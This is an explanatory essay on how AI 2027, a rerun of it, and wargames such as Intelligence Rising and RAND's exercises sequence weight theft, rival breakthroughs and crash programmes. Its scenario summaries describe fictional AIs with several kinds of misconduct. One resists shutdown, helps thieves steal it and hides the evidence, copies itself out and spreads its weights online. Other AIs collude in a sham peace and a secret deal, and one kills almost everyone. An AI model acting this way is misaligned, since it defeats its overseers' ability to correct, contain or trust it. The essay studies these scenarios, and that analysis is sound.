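# Cascading shocks in AI scenarios and wargames: weight theft, rival breakthroughs and government crash programmes

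## What a scenario exercise is and what counts as a shock

A scenario exercise works through a possible future one event at a time, either as a written story or as a game. Three events recur in exercises about advanced AI. In weight theft, someone copies a leading company's model and takes it out of the company's control. In a rival breakthrough, a competitor suddenly draws level with the leader. In a crash programme, a government commits large amounts of money or computing power, or uses emergency powers, to build advanced AI fast. Authors and game designers often put all three into one short sequence. It is an open question whether the real events would tend to arrive together or occur independently.

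A "shock" here means a sudden event, outside a developer's plan, that changes what the developer, its rivals or governments can do. A scheduled product launch does not count, however impressive the product, and neither does a gap between two companies that narrows a little every month.

The three shocks overlap. A rival breakthrough counts as a shock however the rival achieves it, whether through its own research, leaked methods, theft, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs, which copies part of its ability without its weights). A competitor that steals the leader's model and has the chips to run it therefore causes both a weight theft and a rival breakthrough, and anyone counting shocks has to decide whether to count that act once or twice.

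### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

Weights are the learned numbers that a trained AI model uses to turn inputs into outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American think tank RAND, says they encode an AI's "core intelligence". Producing them takes an expensive training run, but the result is a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model or train it further. The written scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, puts a leading model's weights at several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

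When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, users send requests and get answers back, and the company can refuse a customer, patch the model or switch it off. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. After release, anyone can download, change and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulating such models, notes that users can also get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

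A stolen copy differs in that the thief has every reason to keep it private. It may therefore sit in a single building, and a raid or cyberattack might in principle destroy it. But the developer could not be sure that there wasn't another copy elsewhere.

Weight theft also differs from a leak of know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A rival who steals weights has a working model as soon as it can load the file, while one who learns a technique still needs time and chips to train a model with it.

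### Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

A written scenario is a narrative of possible future events in dated order, and its authors choose everything that happens. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and decide what to do in turns. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), players' decisions in a wargame affect the course of events, and the course of events affects their decisions. A written scenario has no players, so it is not a wargame by this test, but the two forms do inform each other. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for their scenario, so agreement between a scenario and a game is not always independent evidence.

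Tabletop exercises about AI are now common. The think tank RAND has run hundreds of sessions of its *"Day After" AGI Games* alone (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one RAND scenario, in which the players acted as a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. In other exercises, the players represent the competitors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, which began with four teams representing two states and two technology corporations. Each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. Teams may keep some actions secret.

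In these games, a turn is a block of game time that can last from a few minutes to several years. An inject is an event that the designers write into the exercise and the players do not choose. Adjudication is the facilitator's ruling on what a player's move achieves. The Ministry of Defence calls it free when umpires rely on their own judgement, rigid when they follow fixed rules, semi-rigid when they apply rules but can overrule them, and consensual when they and the players agree on the outcome. Dice or event cards can add chance.

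In an invented example, three people play a company with the leading model, the company's home government, and a foreign state with a weaker AI industry. Each turn covers three months. In the first turn, the foreign state secretly orders its spies to copy the company's weights, while the company spends its turn on a product launch and does nothing to improve its security. The facilitator gives the theft a one in three chance, says that a one or a two on the die will mean success, and rolls a two, so the foreign state gets the weights. At the start of the second turn, the facilitator reads from a card the designers wrote weeks earlier that a company in another country has matched the leader on every public test. The government player, who has heard this news but doesn't know about the theft, announces an emergency national AI project.

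This game produced a theft, a rival breakthrough and a crash programme within six months, but they were hardly a cascade, though a summary could make them look like one. The theft came from a player's choice and a lucky roll, and it caused nothing that followed. If the roll had been a four, the game would have had only two shocks. The breakthrough came from the designers. Only the crash programme was a response to another shock, and it was one person's response on one afternoon.

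So the origin of each event matters as much as the event. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* recommends scripted injects to designers who want more control over the pressure on players than a live opponent allows. That is a good reason to use injects, but also a reason not to count them as findings. The Ministry of Defence goes further, warning that a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Shocks that coincide in eight games out of ten do not necessarily have an 80% chance of coinciding in the world.

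### Independence and conditional probability

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The tool for checking this is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. To get the probability of B given A, divide the probability that both happen (their joint probability) by the probability of A:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

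If the probability of B given A equals the probability of B, the events are independent, and only then is the joint probability P(A) × P(B).

If the chance of a weight theft in any given year is 20% and the chance of a crash programme is 30% (both numbers are made up), then out of a hundred possible versions of next year, twenty contain a theft and thirty contain a crash programme. Those two figures do not determine how many contain both.

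| How the events relate | Chance of a crash programme, given a theft | Years with both | Theft only | Crash programme only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 |
| Tend to arrive together | 60% | 12 | 8 | 18 | 62 |
| Tend to keep apart | 10% | 2 | 18 | 28 | 52 |

Every row has the same twenty thefts and thirty crash programmes, so the average number of shocks is the same in each. Clustering changes only how the shocks are spread across the years. It produces more quiet years, but also twice as many years in which a government and a developer face a theft and a crash programme at once. With three events, the difference between the rows can be even wider.

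The table doesn't show why events cluster. Conditional probabilities can't identify the cause, because the association runs in both directions. In the middle row, the probability of a crash programme rises from 30% to 60% given a theft, and the probability of a theft rises from 20% to 40% given a crash programme.

One event may cause the other, as when a government discovers a theft and responds with an emergency programme. Or both may have a common cause. For example, a model good enough to be worth stealing may also be good enough to alarm a government. Better server security would prevent both events if the theft causes the programme, but if rising capability causes both, the government would launch its programme even without a theft.

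The events may also cluster only because of how the scenario is written or the game designed. An author needs an eventful plot, and a game designer who has officials for one afternoon has little use for a quiet year. Sometimes one event makes another less likely, as in the bottom row of the table. A state that has just stolen the world's best model has less reason to spend a fortune building its own. More than one of these four relations can hold at once. A theft might provoke a crash programme in the victim's country and postpone one in the thief's, and a novelist might exaggerate the connection.

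### What simultaneous shocks take away

Timing matters because developers and governments need spare time and control of the model to correct mistakes with AI systems, and shocks reduce both. Pausing means halting training or use while people find out what is wrong, which assumes that the developer can accept the delay. Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access as the developer fixes problems, which requires time and control over who has the model. Withdrawal means pulling a model from service, which works only if the developer controls every copy.

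After a weight theft, the developer can still switch off its own copy of the model, but the thief's copy keeps running, and the thief decides who else gets it. The developer can no longer stage that model's release or withdraw it. A pause is still possible and may even be wise, since it gives the developer time to find the hole in its security.

A rival breakthrough, by contrast, leaves the developer in full control of its model but with less time to use that control. The developer can pause, but it loses ground to its rival each month it waits, and a release planned in five careful stages is likely to shrink to two.

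A crash programme also reduces the time available, because emergency programmes come with deadlines, and it takes away some of the developer's authority. A company cannot easily withdraw a model that ministers have declared a national priority. The best argument that a crash programme need not be purely harmful is that a government with emergency powers could order a pause that no company would dare to take alone. However, a government that starts a programme to win a race is unlikely to order a pause at the outset.

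After any one of these shocks, some means of repair remains. If all three happen within a few months, the developer loses sole control of the model, the time to fix it and the freedom to decide alone. It can still retrain its own copy, but its other options lie mostly outside the model: hardening the systems the model might attack, negotiating with whoever else holds it, and tracing copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research priority, on the grounds that prevention is not enough once weights are public.

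Shocks spread over several years would do less damage, because the options grow back. A developer that loses one model to thieves can train the next behind better security. The stolen model also ages. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, a stolen frontier model is within about a year little better than what anyone can download, and much of the thief's advantage falls in the months just after the theft. (Its capacity for harm does not expire in the same way. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack this year can still do so next year against any system that nobody has patched.)

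*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that come close to staging the loss of control over model weights directly. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty at a time, played the role of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet could put pressure on the developer, but the state had publicly funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting the state's own failure. In the second turn, the designers introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safety constraints, and the cabinet lost its leverage. This inject combined two shocks, a rival's arrival and the loss of control over weights. Because the designers chose it, it is not evidence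 of how likely such events are. The players' difficulties are more informative. They found international negotiation too slow for the crisis, and they spent time arguing over whether they were in a national crisis at all.

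## The sequence of events in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, China begins its crash programme months before it steals an American model. The breakthrough comes from the leading American developer, and the United States does not fully nationalise anything before the story splits into its two endings. The usual summary correctly includes the theft, but misstates the rest by having China catch up through a breakthrough and the United States then nationalise its AI industry.

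In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain, which names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent. Both companies are fictional.

### China centralises first

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Hawks in the Communist Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race, and the General Secretary, who has never much liked software companies, gives in and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies must start sharing their findings immediately, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. The collective gets almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to a protected site at the Tianwan nuclear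 power plant.

This is a crash programme, but no shock comes before it. The General Secretary is reacting to China's slow loss of ground in the AI race.

DeepCent's weaker models slow its research, so Chinese intelligence steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. The planners think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 now would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, but the leadership decides to wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain will by then be too hard to break into. On RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights, OpenBrain has reached the third level, which is meant to stop insiders and top criminal gangs. Keeping out a determined state takes the fourth or fifth.

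### The theft and the eight months after it

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which lets the company improve its algorithms three times as fast. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. About 200 of its researchers, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for adding security requirements to the company's defence contract. They come too late. Chinese spies and hackers copy Agent-2's weights, and the White House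 soon knows that a state was behind it. (Russia tries as well and fails, having started too late.)

The President puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI computing power now sits at the Tianwan site, which has no outside connections. China would have been much easier to hit if it had begun to centralise only after the theft. Both countries move forces near Taiwan.

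In March, OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2 working as researchers. One is a way for a model to reason without putting its thoughts into words. The other is an improvement to a training method in which a model first uses a lot of computing power to produce good answers, then learns to produce them with less. The result is Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and is a generation ahead of the model China stole.

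The theft helps DeepCent cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two by August 2027. But OpenBrain's research is much faster by then, so on the scenario's own figures the shorter lead represents more than twice as much progress. AI 2027 measures research speed with a multiplier, where 10x means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. In early 2026 OpenBrain works at about 1.5x, so a six-month lead equals roughly nine months of progress without AI help. It works at 10x in June 2027 and 25x in August, so a two-month lead equals at least twenty months.

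DeepCent's only leap in this part of AI 2027 comes from the theft. The stolen model remains the leader's best for about a month, until Agent-3, so a generous count could treat the theft as a rival breakthrough too.

In August the White House finally grasps how fast AI is improving. It tightens the chip controls again and draws up contingency plans in case the American lead is threatened. One plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government could use it to take the datacentres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Another is a Pentagon plan for physical attacks on Chinese datacentres. The government does not act on either plan at this stage. China, afraid of losing,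 seeks an arms control treaty without success.

In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but shows signs of working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the administration sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to manage OpenBrain jointly. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when the staff protest, and the main story goes no further towards nationalisation.

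### The two endings

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in how the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. DeepCent slips to three months behind by November, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President turns them down because he is winning. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI systems run the factories, at first to speed up a military build-up. This is a crash programme of a sort, though for robots and weapons. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between their countries in 2029, and in 2030 their jointly designed successor kills almost everyone. DeepCent never catches up, and the plan to seize the trailing companies' datacentres is never carried out.

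The slowdown ending is closer to the usual summary. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4, and DeepCent closes in. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, bringing its share to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this in return for places in the merged project. AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization". DeepCent still catches up by December, and OpenBrain's extra computing power doesn't win back a lead until February 2028.

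So this ending has an American crash programme and a rival that draws level, but neither is a response to the theft nine months earlier. Both follow from OpenBrain's decision to stop and repair its model, a correction that brings on something very like a shock. DeepCent catches up without a breakthrough because OpenBrain has paused.

### What drives each step

In the table below, "authors' choice" marks a step whose outcome the authors could have reversed without changing anything earlier in the story. "Rising capability" marks a step that better models would probably have produced even without the preceding shock. The labels are judgements, and some rows fit more than one.

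| Date in the story | Step | Main driver | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China centralises its research | Rising capability | The party reacts to the race as a whole |
| February 2027 | Officials add security terms | Rising capability | Agent-2's hacking skill alarms them |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Rising capability; authors' choice of timing | The model is now worth the one attempt, and the new terms just miss it |
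| February 2027 | Cyberattacks on DeepCent; forces near Taiwan | The theft | The President retaliates |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain's breakthroughs | Rising capability | Copies of Agent-2 do much of the research |
| August 2027 | Plans for seizures and strikes | Rising capability, and partly the theft | Progress frightens officials, and DeepCent is close |
| October 2027 | The memo leaks | Authors' choice | OpenBrain happens to catch Agent-4, and an insider talks |
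| October 2027 | Oversight Committee | The leak | Public anger adds to existing fears |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | American companies merge | The shutdown of Agent-4 | OpenBrain's lead is shrinking |

The theft's only immediate consequence is the retaliation. Before the scenario's endings, none of the three shocks causes another. China starts its crash programme and steals Agent-2 because it is behind, and OpenBrain would have made its March breakthroughs even without the theft.

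The theft does have a slower effect. It helps keep DeepCent only two months behind, and that small gap is the main argument against pausing in both September and October. How much further behind DeepCent would have been without the stolen weights is open to dispute, but in the story the theft does harm by making the leader unwilling to pause when it most needs to.

The October events are less certain, because they depend on someone catching Agent-4. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" nobody would have caught it. In that case there would be no memo to leak, and perhaps no committee.

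AI 2027 also leaves out a further theft, so China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4. In the story, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres after the February theft, so a similar attempt on the much larger Agent-3 would take more than three months. American intelligence is also confident of spotting the preparations for anything bigger. One of the co-authors later wrote in an online discussion that a further theft had been a "toss up" during drafting. They decided against it partly because security could improve quickly and cheaply, and partly because China was only two or three months behind and had less to gain. A researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release disagreed, and thought a single theft less likely than a repeat. The same evidence could therefore have led to a scenario with a different cascade.

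### What the authors claim for it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and that they discarded the result and started again several times. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same place. In addition to the tabletop exercises, of which there were about 25, they received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. One of the five authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

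AI 2027 describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures" and compares the task of writing it to predicting the course of a third world war. It still aims to be accurate, and it endorses neither of its two endings as a plan.

One caveat in AI 2027 bears on whether the shocks belong together. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because until then it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Of the steps in the table, only China's centralisation falls in that period. The theft, the breakthroughs and the American response all come later, when the forecast relies far more on judgement.

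The other caveat is that the pace is uncertain. Over 2027, the story's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, and AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. If politics kept pace with the technology, the eight months from the theft to the Oversight Committee would become more than three years at the slow end. That is long enough for OpenBrain to recover from the theft and for governments to negotiate, so the crises would be separate. At the fast end, the eight months would become about seven weeks, and the crises would overlap.

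### A rerun with several leading companies

One way to test a scenario like this is to change an assumption and see which events still happen. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, does roughly that. Its author, who signs as Steven, wrote it on a research training programme with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it. DeepCent is still more than six months behind.

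Steven also made Agent-4 resist being switched off. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it lets OpenBrain shut it down, which Kokotajlo now concedes was a flaw. The new story has smaller changes too. Making AI systems safe is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion matters more. The story keeps the 2027 dates to avoid complicating the comparison further.

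China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before. The White House sends security staff to all three American companies, which comply but keep racing. Competition pushes them to release powerful models sooner. In early summer, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Congress responds with a law requiring companies to hand over the weights of their best models for national security testing.

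From October the story departs much further from the original:

- In early October, Chinese hackers steal Agent-4. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and it lets them in and hides the evidence, so no American knows.
- A whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 on 10 October. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and late in the month the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.
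- By early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. The President invokes the Defense Production Act and has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris, the reverse of the merger in *AI 2027*.
- On 5 November Agent-4, which has already copied itself out of DeepCent, spreads its weights across the internet. More than a dozen countries start to use it.

The theft, rival breakthrough and American crash programme finally occur in the familiar order, all within about a month. But Washington is responding to intelligence that DeepCent suddenly has a far better model, not to the theft, which it has not noticed. It has also lost its lead partly because it switched off its own best system. Agent-4 arranged the theft, and its behaviour forced the shutdown, so the sequence looks more like the result of a common cause than a chain in which each event triggers the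 next.

The United States has withdrawn Agent-4 and China has frozen it, but after the November release it keeps running in a dozen other places. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre with drones. The story ends with an arms control treaty and a secret deal among the AIs to divide up space.

That a theft, a leaked memo, an oversight committee and the Defense Production Act all turn up again does not prove very much, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events, so nearly the same people were thinking them through again. Steven tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and finished surprisingly close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He does not know whether that reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo finds the pace of events a bit too fast, but he takes it seriously because similar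 things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises.

The rerun also cannot show that closer competition makes theft more likely. The second theft comes from Agent-4's resistance, which was Steven's other change, and it could have happened just as easily with a single dominant company. He gave little weight to the effect of a tighter race because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) in *AI 2027*. The extra companies do change the government's position. When the memo leaks, the hospital deaths have already put the government on alert, and it has a more trustworthy developer to put in charge.

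### How the dates have moved

The authors have revised their dates several times. When they published, their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a note that an updated forecast had put the median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. They moved their dates later again around the turn of the year. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian news report that drew on the *Guardian*, gave their new estimates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

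The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Both forecasts changed mainly because AI coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the forecasters had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. They felt somewhat more confident now that they could also forecast from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which is a recommendation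 and not a forecast, also assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive.

A later start would not by itself spread the shocks over a longer period. Steven argues that much of his story would unfold the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast AI improves once it is doing the research than on when that begins. If he is right, starting three years later would delay all the shocks by three years. For the theft, the breakthrough and the crash programme to be spread over several years, progress would have to be slower after the research is automated, and the forecast's estimate of that pace has an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

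## What players do in tabletop exercises

When players choose their own moves, stealing AI secrets is one of the most common. Governments take over AI companies less often. In some games, the theft comes later, after a rival has pulled ahead or a government has absorbed a company and gained the means to steal.

Most of this evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, where the players decide most of what happens. In RAND's Day After exercises, the designers write the shocks in advance and the players recommend a response, so those exercises can show how people react to a shock but not how often people would cause one.

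### How Intelligence Rising works

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had eight to twelve players in teams of two or three. Some teams played the American and Chinese governments, and others played firms such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent or Baidu.

Each turn, a team can take up to two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, such as signing a treaty, blockading Taiwan or bribing a rival's staff. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. A team that uses one action on espionage has only one left for everything else. The team also divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error. The fourth and highest level is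 "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. If China secretly orders a hack of Alphabet, for example, the facilitator weighs the two sides' cyber power, uses dice to settle the result, and tells only the people who should know. Companies and governments can pool their cyber power in defence, but an attacker can still succeed with a lucky roll.

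When a team deploys AI of the highest level, the facilitator rolls to see whether it is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe result is enough to make the game end badly. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, a figure chosen here for illustration, the game would end well 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two and 34% with three. So in this game a rival that catches up at the end adds to the danger, even if no team takes less care over safety as a result.

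The game's turn structure limits what it can show about cascades. Each turn stands for two years, so everything in *AI 2027* from the theft to the Oversight Committee would fit inside one turn. All the teams also commit to their actions at once, so none can respond to a theft or a government takeover until the next turn, although a player may have seen it coming.

### Where the findings come from

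Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 games. They also helped design the game and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, including espionage and military threats, by how present they had been. The facilitators did this for 17 games (40%). For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote the client a report.

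Saeri gave each of the three facilitators a refresher made from that person's own forms. Each facilitator separately listed the patterns they remembered, then the three met to sort their lists into clusters, ending up with twelve for recurring storylines and strategies. This method is more careful than informal recollection, but it still relies mostly on memory, and the three had been sharing lessons for years. The findings mostly describe frequency with phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games", and include hardly any counts.

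### Theft in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list "the exfiltration of AI model weights or the theft of algorithmic secrets" among the most common events across all their games. A successful hack in the game gains a rival's research secrets, which represent weights among other things. The finding is good evidence that players like to steal, but it doesn't show how often they steal weights in particular.

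All players steal, but governments do so more than companies. In one example, the Chinese government infiltrates Alphabet to watch its research and copy what it finds. In another, the American government and Microsoft jointly attack a secret Tencent project. Governments also use older methods, such as bribing employees of foreign companies.

Players use cyber power for espionage from the early turns, but it matters most towards the end of the game, when they have accumulated more of it. By then, surprisingly often, one bloc leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research. The bloc that is better at hacking then also has more to gain from it. China is in a similar position in *AI 2027*, with capable spies but weaker models.

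Victims often learned of a theft only near the end of the game, so they could not respond to it earlier, even though it might have meant that all their progress was for nothing.

A theft in the final turn can change the race at once. After such thefts, the blocs sometimes escalated to further cyberattacks or military force, and sometimes started negotiating. In other games nobody reacted, and both blocs went on to deploy their systems and roll for safety. Only some of these responses would extend a cascade.

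### Takeovers and breakthroughs

In a large minority of the games, the American and Chinese states competed directly instead of leaving the race to their companies. Because the companies are better at AI research, a state that wants to compete directly often has to nationalise one. The paper counts public-private partnerships as nationalisation, so the category is broader than crash programmes and can include gradual changes, such as a partnership negotiated over several turns.

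Outright nationalisation was mostly Chinese. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to act as one team from the start, often sitting at the same table without anyone telling them to. American governments more often settled for a partnership, usually late in the game, and the company often kept the final say over deployment. They very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the President invokes in both the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and its rerun. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors put this down to the money and influence that companies have by the later turns. (The rules also made an American takeover harder, since the facilitator could demand extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.)

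A takeover can also make a theft more likely. In one example, China nationalises Baidu, which raises its cyber power enough to give it a decisive advantage over the other teams. A gap in cyber power is the most common reason one side can take another's secrets, so a state that has just started a crash programme is better placed to steal. In *AI 2027*, China also centralises its research months before it steals Agent-2.

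Breakthroughs are harder to attribute to the players. Often more than one team reached the highest level of AI on the final turn, partly because teams could build on any basic research that had become public. Sometimes a team had done that research, and sometimes the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery. Facilitators also used outside start-ups as shock events, so at least some of the sudden catching up came from their injects.

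In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the goal first. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to the highest level and launch a joint cyber operation, either to halt the project or to be ready to copy the result. The leader's progress provokes the attempted theft. If the theft succeeds, it also gives the rival a breakthrough, so one operation causes two shocks.

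The paper does not report how often theft, a breakthrough and a takeover occurred in the same game, and the separate frequencies are not enough to work it out. Suppose theft happened in 40 of the 43 games and nationalisation in 17 (both numbers are invented). At least 14 games would then have both, even if theft had no effect on nationalisation. Testing for an effect would require comparing the games with a theft to those without, and the three without would be too few to show much.

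### Who slowed down

In almost every game that reached the point of deployment, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team accepted, though many players knew the arguments about AI safety well. Companies in particular spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the last moment or tried to get somebody else to pay for it.

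Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached the highest level, and the facilitators say those games frequently ended better. But only a few games had an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a serious research programme defected.

The results also give some support to the idea that a crash programme can make a correction easier. Players had their best chance of a good ending when they combined nationalisation with an international agreement, because fewer actors then had to agree. Players combined the two in only a few games, and deception wrecked the agreement in some of them.

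Players in these games could always pause at the end but never did, which shows how little that option is worth as a safeguard. The games don't show that several shocks together caused the refusals to delay, because a company that is about to win has a reason to press on even if its weights haven't been stolen.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises are much shorter. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, said the team had run its two-hour format 52 times across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a session. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, the players discuss options prepared by their staffs, and the meeting ends with a recommendation to the President.

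*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. Participants first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

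Both shocks are injects, meaning events that the organisers introduce, and the scenario includes no theft. The participants' own side makes the breakthrough. The Chinese leadership would see it as a rival's breakthrough, but the exercise simulates only the meeting in Washington, so it cannot show how Beijing would respond.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. A Chinese crash programme could therefore make an American one more likely or less likely, depending on the participants.

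Much of the disagreement was about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Participants who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures, and were more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China. Participants' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Neither the company's word nor the Chinese timetable was enough to settle this, so participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

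When participants discussed how to speed up American companies, they often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A large enough package of these measures would amount to a crash programme. It would also tie the government to the company whose claims it was still trying to verify, which would make it awkward to order a pause.

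### Cyber Surprise puts the breakthrough before the theft

In *Cyber Surprise*, some players responded to a rival's breakthrough by proposing to steal its model. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, summarises RAND's findings from six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials.

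In one scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse and write software and repair its flaws. American spies have long relied on such flaws to get into Chinese networks, but China is now patching them faster than anyone has seen before, and the spies are losing access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but isn't conclusive. The attacker could also be an AI outside its operators' control or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

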